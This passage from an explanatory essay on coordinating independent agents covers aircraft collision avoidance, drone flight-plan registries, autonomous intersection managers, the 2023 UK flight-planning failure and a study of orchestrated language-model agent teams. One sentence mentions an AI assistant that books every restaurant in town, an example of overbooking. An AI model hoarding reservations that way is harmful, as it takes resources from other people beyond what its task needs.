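The two TCAS units had coordinated to issue opposite instructions, as designed. The controller's order came too late to guarantee the required separation, but it could also have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time the aircraft met, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

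The controller did not know about the advisories, which did not appear on his screen. When the Boeing's crew reported theirs, he was occupied with a third airliner at another workstation. He was working alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual part of his conflict alarm and disrupted the telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. TCAS had no information about the controller's order.

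The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for their choice. Their operations manual treated correctly following controllers' instructions as a principal protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU found the international rules on responding to TCAS advisories ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

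### Which order prevails

A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan 17 months earlier, in January 2001. A controller ordered a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS was issuing a climb advisory. The captain followed the controller, and the 747 nearly hit a Japan Airlines DC-10 that was also descending.

The rule now explicitly says that if a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, the pilots follow the advisory and must not manoeuvre against it. They tell the controller as soon as they can. A controller who receives that report must not give the aircraft a contrary instruction, and is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft until it has returned to its assigned height or the controller has confirmed that normal separation is restored.

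Ranking TCAS above the controller in the last half-minute makes sense because TCAS updates every second and can direct both aircraft at once, whereas a controller has to speak to them in turn. Some countries now send resolution advisories to controllers' screens, but elsewhere a controller learns of one only when a pilot reports it. This means that often only the crew know they have received contradictory orders, so they need a rule for choosing between them.

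The same problem can arise wherever agents answer to both a protocol and an arbiter. The protocol and the arbiter may each provide a workable plan, but it can be dangerous for one agent to follow the protocol while another follows the arbiter. Each agent's safe move depends on which authority the other will obey, so the agents need a common order of priority before the conflict starts. At Überlingen, either order of priority could have prevented the collision if both crews had applied it.

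Crews may not follow the rule, so engineers also changed the TCAS software. Version 7.0 could already reverse an advisory if the other aircraft moved unexpectedly, but the FAA describes a weakness when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending because only one crew was following its advisory. Version 7.1 detects this situation and can reverse the advisories. In a case like Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would be told to climb while the Tupolev kept descending. The computers can make only one such reversal in a coordinated encounter, so it could fail if a crew changed its mind again.

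Version 7.1 also replaced a misleading instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "Level off, level off". *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports many cases in which pilots who heard the old instruction increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

The standard for version 7.1 was ready in 2008. According to dates the FAA presented in 2024, the international deadline was January 2014 for new aircraft and January 2017 for existing ones. The later deadline was more than 14 years after the collision. Upgrading a protocol takes time when thousands of separately owned agents have to install the new version.

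Some crews still disobey resolution advisories. In 2011 a Germanwings airliner and a small business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other over Switzerland. According to a news summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, Swiss investigators said that a controller's clearance had brought the two aircraft together, and that one crew began to follow its resolution advisory but then followed the controller instead.

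### ACAS X

TCAS II relies largely on fixed thresholds and projected paths. Its successor, ACAS X, uses the probabilities of what the aircraft might do next. ACAS Xa is for airliners and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the underlying method. They describe an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. They assign a very large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advisory. They use a statistical model to calculate the probability of each possible state one second later.

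A computer solves the problem backwards, long before any flight. It starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works back one step at a time. With k steps left, the cost of being in state s is:

J_k(s) = min_a [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J_(k−1)(s′)]

Here a is a possible action, including issuing no advisory, and C(s, a) is its immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over every s′. The formula selects the action with the lowest total of immediate cost and expected future cost. The results go into a table on board the aircraft. In flight, the system estimates how likely each state is from imperfect measurements and uses the table to find the action with the lowest expected cost.

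Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of a near collision is 2 in 1,000 without an alert and 2 in 10,000 with one, the expected penalty is 20 without an alert and 12 with one, so the system issues the alert. If the chances are 5 in 10,000 and 5 in 100,000, the expected penalties are 5 and 10.5, so it waits. In the real table, the expected penalty for waiting accounts for the fact that the system can still alert a second later.

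The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by US accident investigators, cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent compared with the existing system. These figures come from simulations of encounters drawn from real traffic, so they depend on how well the simulated pilots and aircraft match real ones. Fewer alerts would also help, because pilots can lose confidence in a system that often raises false alarms.

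Engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but no ACAS Xa system had entered service as of the NTSB's January 2026 report. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that they could not certify for use in Europe, and European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

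### Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The controller had left it to the helicopter's pilots to stay clear of the airliner, which was too low for its TCAS to issue a resolution advisory. Unlike the Überlingen collision, this one did not involve opposite orders from separate systems.

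Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", meaning they would keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed. FAA guidance sets no minimum distance for visual separation. The airliner was 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five approaching from the south. It was turning towards a different runway from the others. The crew could have learned this from the word "circling", but poor radio reception had cut it out. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the airliner.

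The controller was handling helicopters and aeroplanes, up to 12 aircraft in the last two minutes. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Homendy presented an analysis of how delegation affected the controller's attention. Visual separation had worked so often that he expected the helicopter to stay clear, which made it harder for him to notice that it was not.

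A conflict alarm sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. Controllers often heard such alarms, even for aircraft that were moving apart, and the alarm did not distinguish urgent conflicts from minor ones. The controller asked whether the helicopter's crew could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

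The airliner's pilots received a traffic advisory at about the time the controller asked his question. FAA guidance barred them from manoeuvring on that advisory alone. They were too low to receive a resolution advisory, because they were about 450 feet above the ground and TCAS II does not issue one below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The helicopter's transponder let TCAS detect it, but the helicopter had no TCAS of its own. The controller had not warned the airliner's crew about the helicopter, and they could not hear its transmissions because helicopters used a separate frequency. They saw the helicopter about a second before impact.

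Engineers had set the 900-foot limit to reduce false alarms. Early systems could mistake an aircraft waiting on the ground for a threat to one that was landing. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but regulators never lowered the limit to match.

Simulations of the accident suggest that better onboard equipment could have helped. In results that Wagner (2026) presented for the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, ACAS Xa with its lower limit reduced to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. ACAS Xa currently has the same limits as TCAS II, so installing it without that change would only have given the crew a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. Giving the helicopter a developmental version of ACAS Xr cut the risk by more than half, even with the airliner's limits unchanged. These results apply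 to one encounter and do not show how many unnecessary low-altitude advisories a 300-foot limit would produce at a busy airport.

The NTSB placed much of the blame on the wider system. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed the route was designed so that staying at or below its published altitude would keep them clear of airliners. The controller, meanwhile, was relying on the pilots to separate themselves in flight. The onboard collision avoidance system could not compensate for either mistake because its strongest function was unavailable at that height.

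### When the priority rule is wrong

One objection to always putting TCAS above the controller is that TCAS will sometimes be wrong. It relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. If that aircraft is 200 feet below but reports being 300 feet above, an advisory to descend could cause a collision. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a climb or descent that avoids one aircraft may bring the plane too close to the terrain. A controller or pilot may have information that TCAS lacks.

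The FAA acknowledges that TCAS causes some near collisions, but its safety study estimated that the total number with TCAS was less than a tenth of what it would have been without the system. That supports following TCAS as a general policy, though it cannot show that every advisory is right or how much safer a policy with well-chosen exceptions might be.

The current rules allow exceptions. Warnings about the ground and about sudden changes in wind take precedence over TCAS alerts, and pilots may reject an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Putting ground warnings first makes sense because they come from instruments that measure a danger TCAS does not detect. The visual exception is riskier because it depends on the kind of judgement that failed in Washington, where a pilot twice reported seeing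 an aircraft that he had not positively identified.

Coordinated advisories assume that both crews will comply, so a pilot who rejects one for a good reason can still make the other crew's manoeuvre dangerous. Version 7.1 can sometimes compensate by reversing the advisories, but it first has to detect the deviation, with perhaps 20 seconds left.

Human error is a reason to allow pilots less discretion. By one European estimate from 2017, pilots follow about a quarter of resolution advisories inaccurately. Airbus offers an autopilot function that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre. It removes the pilot's delay and the risk of the pilot misunderstanding the instruction, but it would carry out a mistaken advisory just as promptly.

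## Registries of who is acting and what they plan

TCAS acts in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. If the operators of the two aircraft had seen each other's plans before take-off, one could have left a little later and neither aircraft would have needed to swerve. A registry of flight plans lets operators do this without putting anyone in charge. The most developed example is drone traffic management, where competing delivery companies already plan around one another's flights.

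### What the registry holds

F3548, which the standards body ASTM approved in 2021, sets out how drone-planning services work together. Each drone operator runs its own service or uses a contractor's. The service describes a flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with boundaries, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. Two plans conflict if a block in one overlaps a block in the other in both space and time.

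The registry in F3548, called the Discovery and Synchronization Service, holds only an outline of each plan, including its times, rough extent and the web address of the service that manages it. That service keeps the exact blocks. InterUSS, an open-source project that publishes a working version of the registry, explains in *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* that the registry neither stores nor processes flight details. Each plan also has a version number, a string of 16 to 128 characters that changes whenever the plan does.

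### One flight

Suppose a parcel company wants to fly from its depot to a house at 14:00. Its service draws up the blocks and queries the registry for plans that overlap that area. The registry returns the outlines, and the service contacts each plan's manager, who sends the exact blocks, the flight's priority and the current version number. The registry does not give out the version numbers of other companies' plans, so a service can get them only by fetching the details.

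The service then compares the exact blocks with its own. If they clash, it can delay the flight, change its height or choose another street. It then submits the plan to the registry with the current version number of every overlapping plan. If a number is missing or out of date, the registry rejects the request and lists the plans concerned, which InterUSS checks with an automated test. Otherwise, the registry records the plan, assigns it a version number and returns a list of the services that have subscribed to updates about that area. The parcel company's service sends those services the details directly.

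Before take-off, the service changes the plan's state from "accepted" to "activated", which again requires a full set of version numbers. It also holds a subscription covering its own blocks, so other services notify it of later changes. If the drone strays outside its blocks, the service marks the plan "nonconforming", or "contingent" if the drone cannot return to the plan. These two changes don't require version numbers, because a drone blown off course by a gust cannot find a free route first. Other services can then request the drone's live position.

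### Two services at once

Suppose services A and B are both planning flights over the same street corner at 14:05, and a third plan, P, is already in the registry. Real version numbers are long, so this example uses the short forms p7 and a1.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:50:00 | A and B each query the registry, which lists only P. |
| 13:50:01 | Both fetch P's details and its version number, p7. Neither route clashes with P. |
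| 13:50:03 | A submits its plan with p7. The registry accepts it, and its version number is a1. |
| 13:50:04 | B submits its plan with p7. The registry rejects it because a1 is missing, and names A's plan. |
| 13:50:05 | B fetches A's details, including a1, and finds the clash at the corner. |
| 13:50:06 | B delays its flight by two minutes and submits p7 and a1. The registry accepts the plan. |

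Unlike the two warehouse agents, A and B each create a new record, so neither overwrites anything. The registry therefore has to check the versions of the other plans that each service relied on, and process the two requests one after the other even if they arrive together.

A service never has to wait for a lock, but it may have to try several times. Suppose planning takes two seconds, and other plans in the area change at random, once every 20 seconds on average. The chance that nothing changes in those two seconds is e^(−2/20), or about 90 per cent, so a service needs 1.1 attempts on average. If a plan changes every second on average, the chance falls to 14 per cent and the average rises to 7.4 attempts. A language-model agent that took two minutes to plan would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of success per attempt, even if plans changed only once every 20 seconds.

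Traffic was much lighter in the FAA's 2022 and 2023 field test, which used six companies' services and both real and simulated flights. According to the FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023), operators at the New York site needed an average of one attempt to get a plan accepted with three of the services and two with a fourth, and they never needed more than three attempts. The busier of the site's two areas peaked at 18 simultaneous operations.

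### What the registry never checks

After its first rejection, B could have fetched a1, ignored the clash and submitted the same route again, and the registry would have accepted it. The version numbers show that B obtained A's current plan, but not that B avoided A's route. The registry can't compare the routes because it doesn't hold them. It also doesn't check whether the drone exists, can keep to its schedule or follows its plan.

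The registry can reject a plan even when the two routes don't clash. One service may register a large box around a winding route. Another service whose plan is rejected may then fetch the route's details, find that the drones never come close to each other, and resubmit its plan unchanged.

Avoiding conflicts therefore depends on every service's software. InterUSS publishes tests that can be run on this software before a service joins, and CANSO (2024), the trade association for air traffic control providers, notes that authorities can also use them to monitor services continuously. The tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. In the FAA's trial, the companies found further problems when they flew together, including problems with handling priorities and rerouting drones in flight, and fixed them before the final demonstrations.

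### Who gives way

When two plans have equal priority, the one registered first normally stands, and the later operator plans around it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) makes this a legal rule. It gives priority to special operations, such as police and rescue flights, and otherwise requires services to process requests in order of arrival. F3548 itself lets each service choose how to resolve a conflict. ASTM is planning a revision, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, that covers priority, negotiation and fairness.

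The American scheme has had two priority levels since early 2026. *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning note by Lamprecht at the drone company DroneUp, describes how they work. An operator that wants high priority for a flight must justify it to a committee of participants. The flight may then overlap low-priority plans, including those of drones already in the air. A low-priority drone still on the ground cannot activate its plan until the overlap is gone. If it is already flying, its operator receives a warning, and the pilot decides what to do without orders from the registry.

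European services have more power over their customers. They must reject a request that overlaps an existing authorisation, unless the new flight has priority, and they can change or withdraw an authorisation during the flight. Each service therefore arbitrates for its customers, but no single body decides for everyone.

### In the United States

In May 2025 the delivery companies Wing and Flytrex began coordinating their daily flights in this way, which Wing (2025) described as a first for two commercial drone services in the United States. The scheme grew out of an FAA request for proposals to reduce the risk of drone collisions. Operators around Dallas wrote the rules and run the services, and the FAA accepted the result. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations* (2026), which relies heavily on an interview with Wing's head of traffic management, reports that about 15 companies now take part,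 with around 5,000 flights a day and 500,000 in the first five months of 2026.

The best published results cover two sites near Dallas in January and February 2026. Flytrex and Wing recorded no conflicts there in about 8,000 deliveries, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026). Both companies had drones in the air at the same time on 30 of the 31 days they flew, and at one site Wing's base was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. This is encouraging, but the companies compiled the figures themselves and did not say how many flights would have clashed without the scheme. The true conflict rate could also be as high as about 1 in 2,700 deliveries, which would still leave a 5 per cent chance of recording none in 8,000.

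The legal basis is still provisional. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. CANSO reports that the rule would require drones to deconflict their plans over populated areas. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, which has been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since 10 July. The FAA missed the deadline and the review continues, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

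### In Europe

The European Union wrote its law first but has far less traffic. Its 2021 regulation lets member states designate "U-space" areas where drones may fly only with the support of certified services, including one that authorises every flight. The first area, San Salvo on Italy's Adriatic coast, began operating on 1 January 2026. Amazon had already abandoned its plan to deliver parcels there, so the area serves experiments, special operations and emergencies, according to Avion Tourism Magazine's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025).

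The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposes to let member states drop the authorisation service where there is little traffic. The area would have to lie outside cities, ports and controlled airspace, and drones would separate themselves in flight using information about nearby traffic, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* (2026). At a consultation in July 2026 several member states had doubts, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA/EC “U-space light” proposal hangs in the balance* (2026) described the outcome as uncertain. In September four industry groups objected that the proposal would require drones to "remain well clear" of other aircraft without firmly defining the phrase, according to *EASA proposes U-space Light* (2026) by FLARM, which sells collision-avoidance equipment and welcomes the change.

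### Stale entries

An entry can go out of date in two ways. If an operator cancels a flight and its service fails to delete the plan, the registry wastes space by showing empty air as occupied. The dangerous case is when a drone leaves its blocks and nobody updates the plan, because the registry then shows the air the drone is in as empty. Any registry of changing facts, including one of AI agents, has both problems.

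Registries usually deal with abandoned entries by giving each one an expiry time. Every plan in F3548 has one, and the registry won't accept a plan whose end time has already passed. Choosing how long a plan should last is difficult. If a drone needs 30 seconds to cross a block and its operator reserves ten minutes in case of delay, the block is empty for 95 per cent of the reservation. With only one minute reserved, a small delay forces the operator to plan again.

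The monitoring service tracks each drone, compares its position with its plan, and warns others nearby if the drone has left its blocks. This requires a working data link throughout the flight. The EU regulation lets each member state decide whether to make the service compulsory.

When a service crashes, all its plans can go out of date at once, with nobody to supply the details. F3548 provides for a party that can mark a service as "down", which removes some of that service's rights in the registry. But participants have to trust someone with the power to suspend a competitor, and that party could use it by mistake. The FAA's report listed this function among those that still needed work.

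### False entries

Processing plans in order of arrival rewards operators for booking early and overbooking. A company unsure which of ten parcels will be ready could reserve routes for all ten, much as the AI assistant in Hammond and colleagues' example books every restaurant in town. A hostile participant could fill a district's airspace with plans for flights it doesn't intend to make.

F3548 requires services to identify themselves with digital credentials that expire within an hour. The credentials show who filed a plan but not whether the plan is honest. The standard also has a function that measures how well each operator keeps to its plans over time, which the FAA's report lists among the gaps. This function would expose operators whose drones often stray, but it could also encourage them to reserve more airspace than they need, since a drone is less likely to leave a larger block.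 To discourage this, participants could charge for reserved airspace or limit how much each company may hold, though either measure would also burden honest companies with uncertain demand. Participants would also need someone to set the price and hear complaints.

### Aircraft outside the registry

The American scheme addresses only collisions between participating drones, in uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet. Helicopters, light aeroplanes and hobbyists' drones can use the same airspace without filing a plan. The EU regulation explicitly exempts some of these aircraft, including those flown by members of authorised model aircraft clubs and many drones under 250 grams.

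One remedy is to make more aircraft visible. Part 108 would require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if they do not broadcast their position, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. This reverses the usual expectation that drones keep clear of crewed aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Private pilots would have to buy equipment or give way to small drones that they may not be able to see. The alternative is to put sensors on the drones, which adds weight and expense but also detects aircraft that ignore every rule.

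### Business plans

A delivery company's flight plans reveal where its customers live and how fast it is growing. F3548 limits this disclosure by keeping the details out of the registry and sharing them only between services interested in the same airspace. A rival that plans many flights in a district can still learn a lot. The American participants have therefore agreed to delete one another's data within 45 days unless an authority needs it for an investigation, but compliance is hard to verify.

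Keeping routes secret also reduces safety, because each service must be trusted to check for clashes itself. A registry that held every exact route could do the checking, but its operator would then see everyone's business.

### When the network splits

The version check works only if there is one agreed list of plans. An organisation that wants the registry to survive a computer failure will keep several copies, and the connection between them can fail. If A registers its plan at one copy and B at another while the connection is down, both may get the same street corner at the same time.

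The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, shows that no design can avoid this problem entirely. It states that if several computers store data that users can read and write, and the network between them can lose any number of messages, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its request and its response, so a read that starts after a write has finished returns the value from that write or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working computer eventually gets a proper response.

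The proof needs only two computers. Suppose the network drops every message between them. A service writes a new plan to the first computer, which must respond if the system is available. Another service then reads from the second computer, which must also respond. But the second computer never received the plan, so its answer omits it, and the system is not consistent.

A system can offer both consistency and availability while the network is working, so it has to choose between them only during a network split. The theorem is often summarised as "choose two out of three" from consistency, availability and tolerance of network splits, which is misleading because network operators cannot choose to have no splits.

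When copies of a registry lose contact with one another, it is safer to refuse new flights, because a drone that cannot register stays on the ground and its parcel is merely late. With three copies, the registry can require two to agree on each change. If one copy loses contact, the other two carry on and only the isolated one refuses requests. Each registration then takes longer because the copies have to exchange messages first, and if all three lose contact with one another, nobody can register anything. Drones already in the air can't wait for the network to recover. A nearby drone's position from ten seconds ago is better than none if it is time-stamped, so a traffic display should keep showing old data while the registry refuses new plans.

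FLARM criticised the European design on related grounds in 2021, arguing that reserving airspace is the one function for which rival services must stay tightly synchronised. It recommended a single central system instead. A central system avoids conflicting copies of the data, but a service that loses its connection cannot register a flight, and no service can register one if the central computer fails.

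## Arbiters that decide for everyone

An arbiter resolves conflicts on behalf of the agents, whereas the drone registry leaves companies to resolve their own. Agents follow the arbiter's ruling even if they would have reached a different answer among themselves. The arbiter can be a human controller or a program, and one of the best-studied programs of this kind manages a simulated road junction without traffic lights.

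### Booking a crossing

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes an intersection where self-driving cars book their crossings in advance. A program called the intersection manager, which the paper describes as an "arbiter agent", takes the bookings. An approaching car radios its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it will turn.

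The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's journey across them step by step. If the car would need a tile that another car has reserved for that moment, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and replies with the exit lane and acceleration the car must keep to. It tries at most two versions of each journey, one with the car speeding up as fast as it can and one with it holding its speed. A car without a confirmed reservation may not enter the junction.

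Suppose a northbound car has reserved the centre of the junction from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds, and an eastbound car requests a path that would reach the same tiles at 10.2. The manager rejects the request, and the eastbound car slows down and sends a new one. The new path reaches the centre at 10.8, which leaves a large enough safety margin, so the manager accepts it.

At first, serving requests in order meant that a car stuck at the front of a queue could be blocked by cars behind it, which had already booked the tiles it needed because they expected to speed up soon. Those cars could not get past it to use their bookings, so they eventually cancelled, but others might then do the same. Dresner and Stone solved this by having the manager estimate how far away each car is by multiplying its planned arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. A car due in 4 seconds at 20 metres per second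 counts as 80 metres away. Once the manager refuses a car, it refuses every car farther back in that lane until a nearer one gets a reservation.

A lost message only causes a delay, because a car that receives no reply has no reservation and must slow down. But the manager can't physically stop a car from entering without permission, so its rulings protect against collisions only when cars follow them.

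### How much time it saves

The first simulations used one lane in each direction and cars that could neither turn nor accelerate inside the junction. In the heaviest traffic, about one car a second, cars arrived faster than traffic lights could clear them on a 10-, 30- or 50-second cycle. A manager with a two-by-two grid of tiles added less than 0.1 seconds to the average trip. In a fuller version with turning cars, three lanes each way and a 24-by-24 grid, the average delay peaked at about 0.35 seconds.

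The way the manager divided the junction into tiles affected delays. A three-by-three grid caused longer delays than a two-by-two grid because cars travelling in opposite directions both needed the middle row, so the manager detected conflicts that did not exist. With a single tile, heavy traffic eventually came to a standstill because each refused car crossed more slowly and held the tile for longer, which caused the manager to refuse the next car.

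Human drivers cannot take part in this scheme because they cannot book by radio, so Dresner and Stone gave the manager ordinary traffic lights to direct them. The manager reserves every tile that a driver with a green light might use, while self-driving cars can still cross on red if they have a reservation. This keeps everyone safe but loses much of the time the scheme saves. The large savings came only with a pattern of lights that suits roads where fewer than about one driver in ten is human. When 5 per cent of drivers were human, those drivers waited longer in light traffic than they would have at normal lights.

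### A car stops in the middle

The manager saves time by letting cars pass very close to one another. Many of these passes look like imminent collisions to a car's own sensors, so Dresner and Stone programmed the cars to ignore other vehicles while crossing and rely on the manager. They then tested what would happen if one car suddenly stopped.

| Manager's response | Average cars crashed, 3 lanes each way | Average cars crashed, 6 lanes each way |
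|---|---|---|
| Keeps granting reservations | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also sends an emergency message that every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The counts cover the minute after the breakdown and include the car that caused it. In the first case, cars kept driving into the wreckage because they had permission. Most of the improvement came from refusing new reservations. The emergency message helped further because cars that received it used their own sensors again and stayed out of the junction if they could still stop in time.

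The design switches off an agent-side safeguard to gain speed, then relies on that safeguard when the arbiter's plan fails. The manager also has to detect the failure, and the figures in the table are for a manager that does so immediately. When Dresner and Stone delayed the manager's reaction by five seconds, about as many cars crashed as when it reacted immediately but no car received the message.

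They argue that the trade is still worth making. US research attributed more than 95 per cent of road accidents to driver error. If self-driving cars eliminated those accidents and the remaining 5 per cent each involved 3.2 cars instead of one, the number of crashed cars would fall from 100 to about 16. The estimate assumes that the driving software makes no serious errors, and it counts cars, not injuries.

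### Quiet junctions

A manager needs equipment at every junction, which would be hard to justify on a quiet street. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) therefore presents a version in which the cars coordinate by radio instead. Within 75 metres of the junction, each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim with its lane, its turn, and when it will enter and leave. If two cars' paths cross and their times overlap, fixed rules determine which claim takes priority.

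A car stopped at the junction has priority over one that is still moving. Between two moving cars, the one due to leave the junction first has priority. Further rules break ties, and the last favours the car with the lower vehicle identification number, much as TCAS compares aircraft addresses. The car without priority claims a later time. A car must broadcast its claim for at least 0.4 seconds before entering, so that other cars have a chance to receive it.

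VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated a junction with one lane each way. Below 0.2 cars a second, or 720 an hour, their protocol caused almost no delay, compared with about 3 seconds for a stop sign and 18 for traffic lights. At about 0.4 cars a second, traffic began to back up under the protocol, but traffic lights could still handle the flow. The managed junction of the same size handled about one car a second with hardly any delay, but its cars could not turn, so the comparison is rough. On these figures, a manager adds little below about 700 cars an hour and becomes worthwhile at around 1,400.

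The choice between the two designs depends on how they handle lost messages as well as on traffic volume. A car that receives no messages has no permission to enter a managed junction, but under the cars' own protocol it treats the way as clear. The protocol worked normally when the radio lost fewer than 40 per cent of messages. With losses between 40 and 60 per cent, 5 of 1,200 half-hour simulations included a collision, and at 70 per cent, 7 of 200 did. These are very poor radio conditions, but with a manager the same losses would have caused delays rather than collisions.

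The protocol also rewards lying, because a moving car that claims to have stopped gets priority over cars that honestly report that they are moving. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest spot checks at random junctions, with penalties, which would require an outside authority after all.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A manager that answers requests in order can miss a better schedule. Suppose an eastbound car requests the junction first, and then a northbound and a southbound car, which could safely cross together, request the same two seconds. First come, first served makes the two later cars wait two seconds each, four in total. Letting them go first would delay only the eastbound car, by two seconds. To find such improvements, the manager has to compare combinations of decisions, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more cars make requests.

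Computer scientists study a general version of this problem called multi-agent path finding. Each agent has a start and a goal on a map, and the planner has to find routes without collisions between agents. If a robot on a grid can wait or move in any of four directions, it has five choices at each step. Ten robots have nearly 10 million joint choices, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

Good algorithms rule out most of these without examining them. But Jingjin Yu and Steven LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the routes with the lowest total travel time is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as Shoham and Tennenholtz's search for useful laws. Finding collision-free routes without minimizing travel time is much easier.

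Central planners therefore often plan for one agent at a time, fitting each new route around the earlier ones. This is fast but can fail to find a solution that exists. Suppose two robots must swap ends of a corridor that is one robot wide, with a single lay-by next to the first robot. Planning for the second robot first works, because it can go straight down the corridor while the first waits in the lay-by. But if the planner starts with the first robot, it sends that robot straight down the corridor, which leaves no route for the second.

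Dresner and Stone's junction avoids this problem because a car that cannot get a reservation can wait outside. An arbiter can use a quick, imperfect planner if it can safely refuse requests, but it needs a much better one if the agents cannot stop, as with aircraft in flight.

### One flight plan, 28 August 2023

Air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom depend on software that converts airlines' flight plans into a form their systems can use. On 28 August 2023, this software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross UK airspace. The route included two waypoints, or named positions on the map, thousands of miles apart that shared a three-letter code.

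The software confused the two while working out where the flight would leave UK airspace. It could not interpret the result, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down as well. All this took less than 20 seconds.

The controllers had about four hours of already processed flight plans, and staff began entering new ones by hand. Manual entry was far too slow for normal traffic, so NATS, which runs the service, restricted the number of flights. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*. According to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*, the panel's interim report found that about 700,000 passengers were affected. Of these, 300,000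 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and 300,000 had shorter delays.

The software that failed supported the controllers, who were the arbiters. They could still keep aircraft apart, but they could accept only as much traffic as they had reliable plans for. An arbiter can therefore lose most of its capacity when a supporting system fails, even if its judgement is unaffected. Shutting down was a reasonable response to data the software could not interpret, but setting aside the one plan and processing the rest would have done far less damage.

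The backup was useless because it had the same fault. If two machines each fail on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one day in a million. But the second machine offers no protection against a flight plan that stops both.

### Teams of language models

Developers who build teams of language-model agents often put one agent in charge. This agent, usually called an orchestrator, divides the task among the others, then checks and combines their results. It does more than settle conflicts, but like an arbiter, it can overrule the other agents.

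Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements: a single agent, agents working independently, agents that debate one another, agents under an orchestrator, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct discussion. In a revised version, they ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six task sets covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. All the arrangements had the same tools and the same overall budget for reasoning.

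| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra reasoning turns | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

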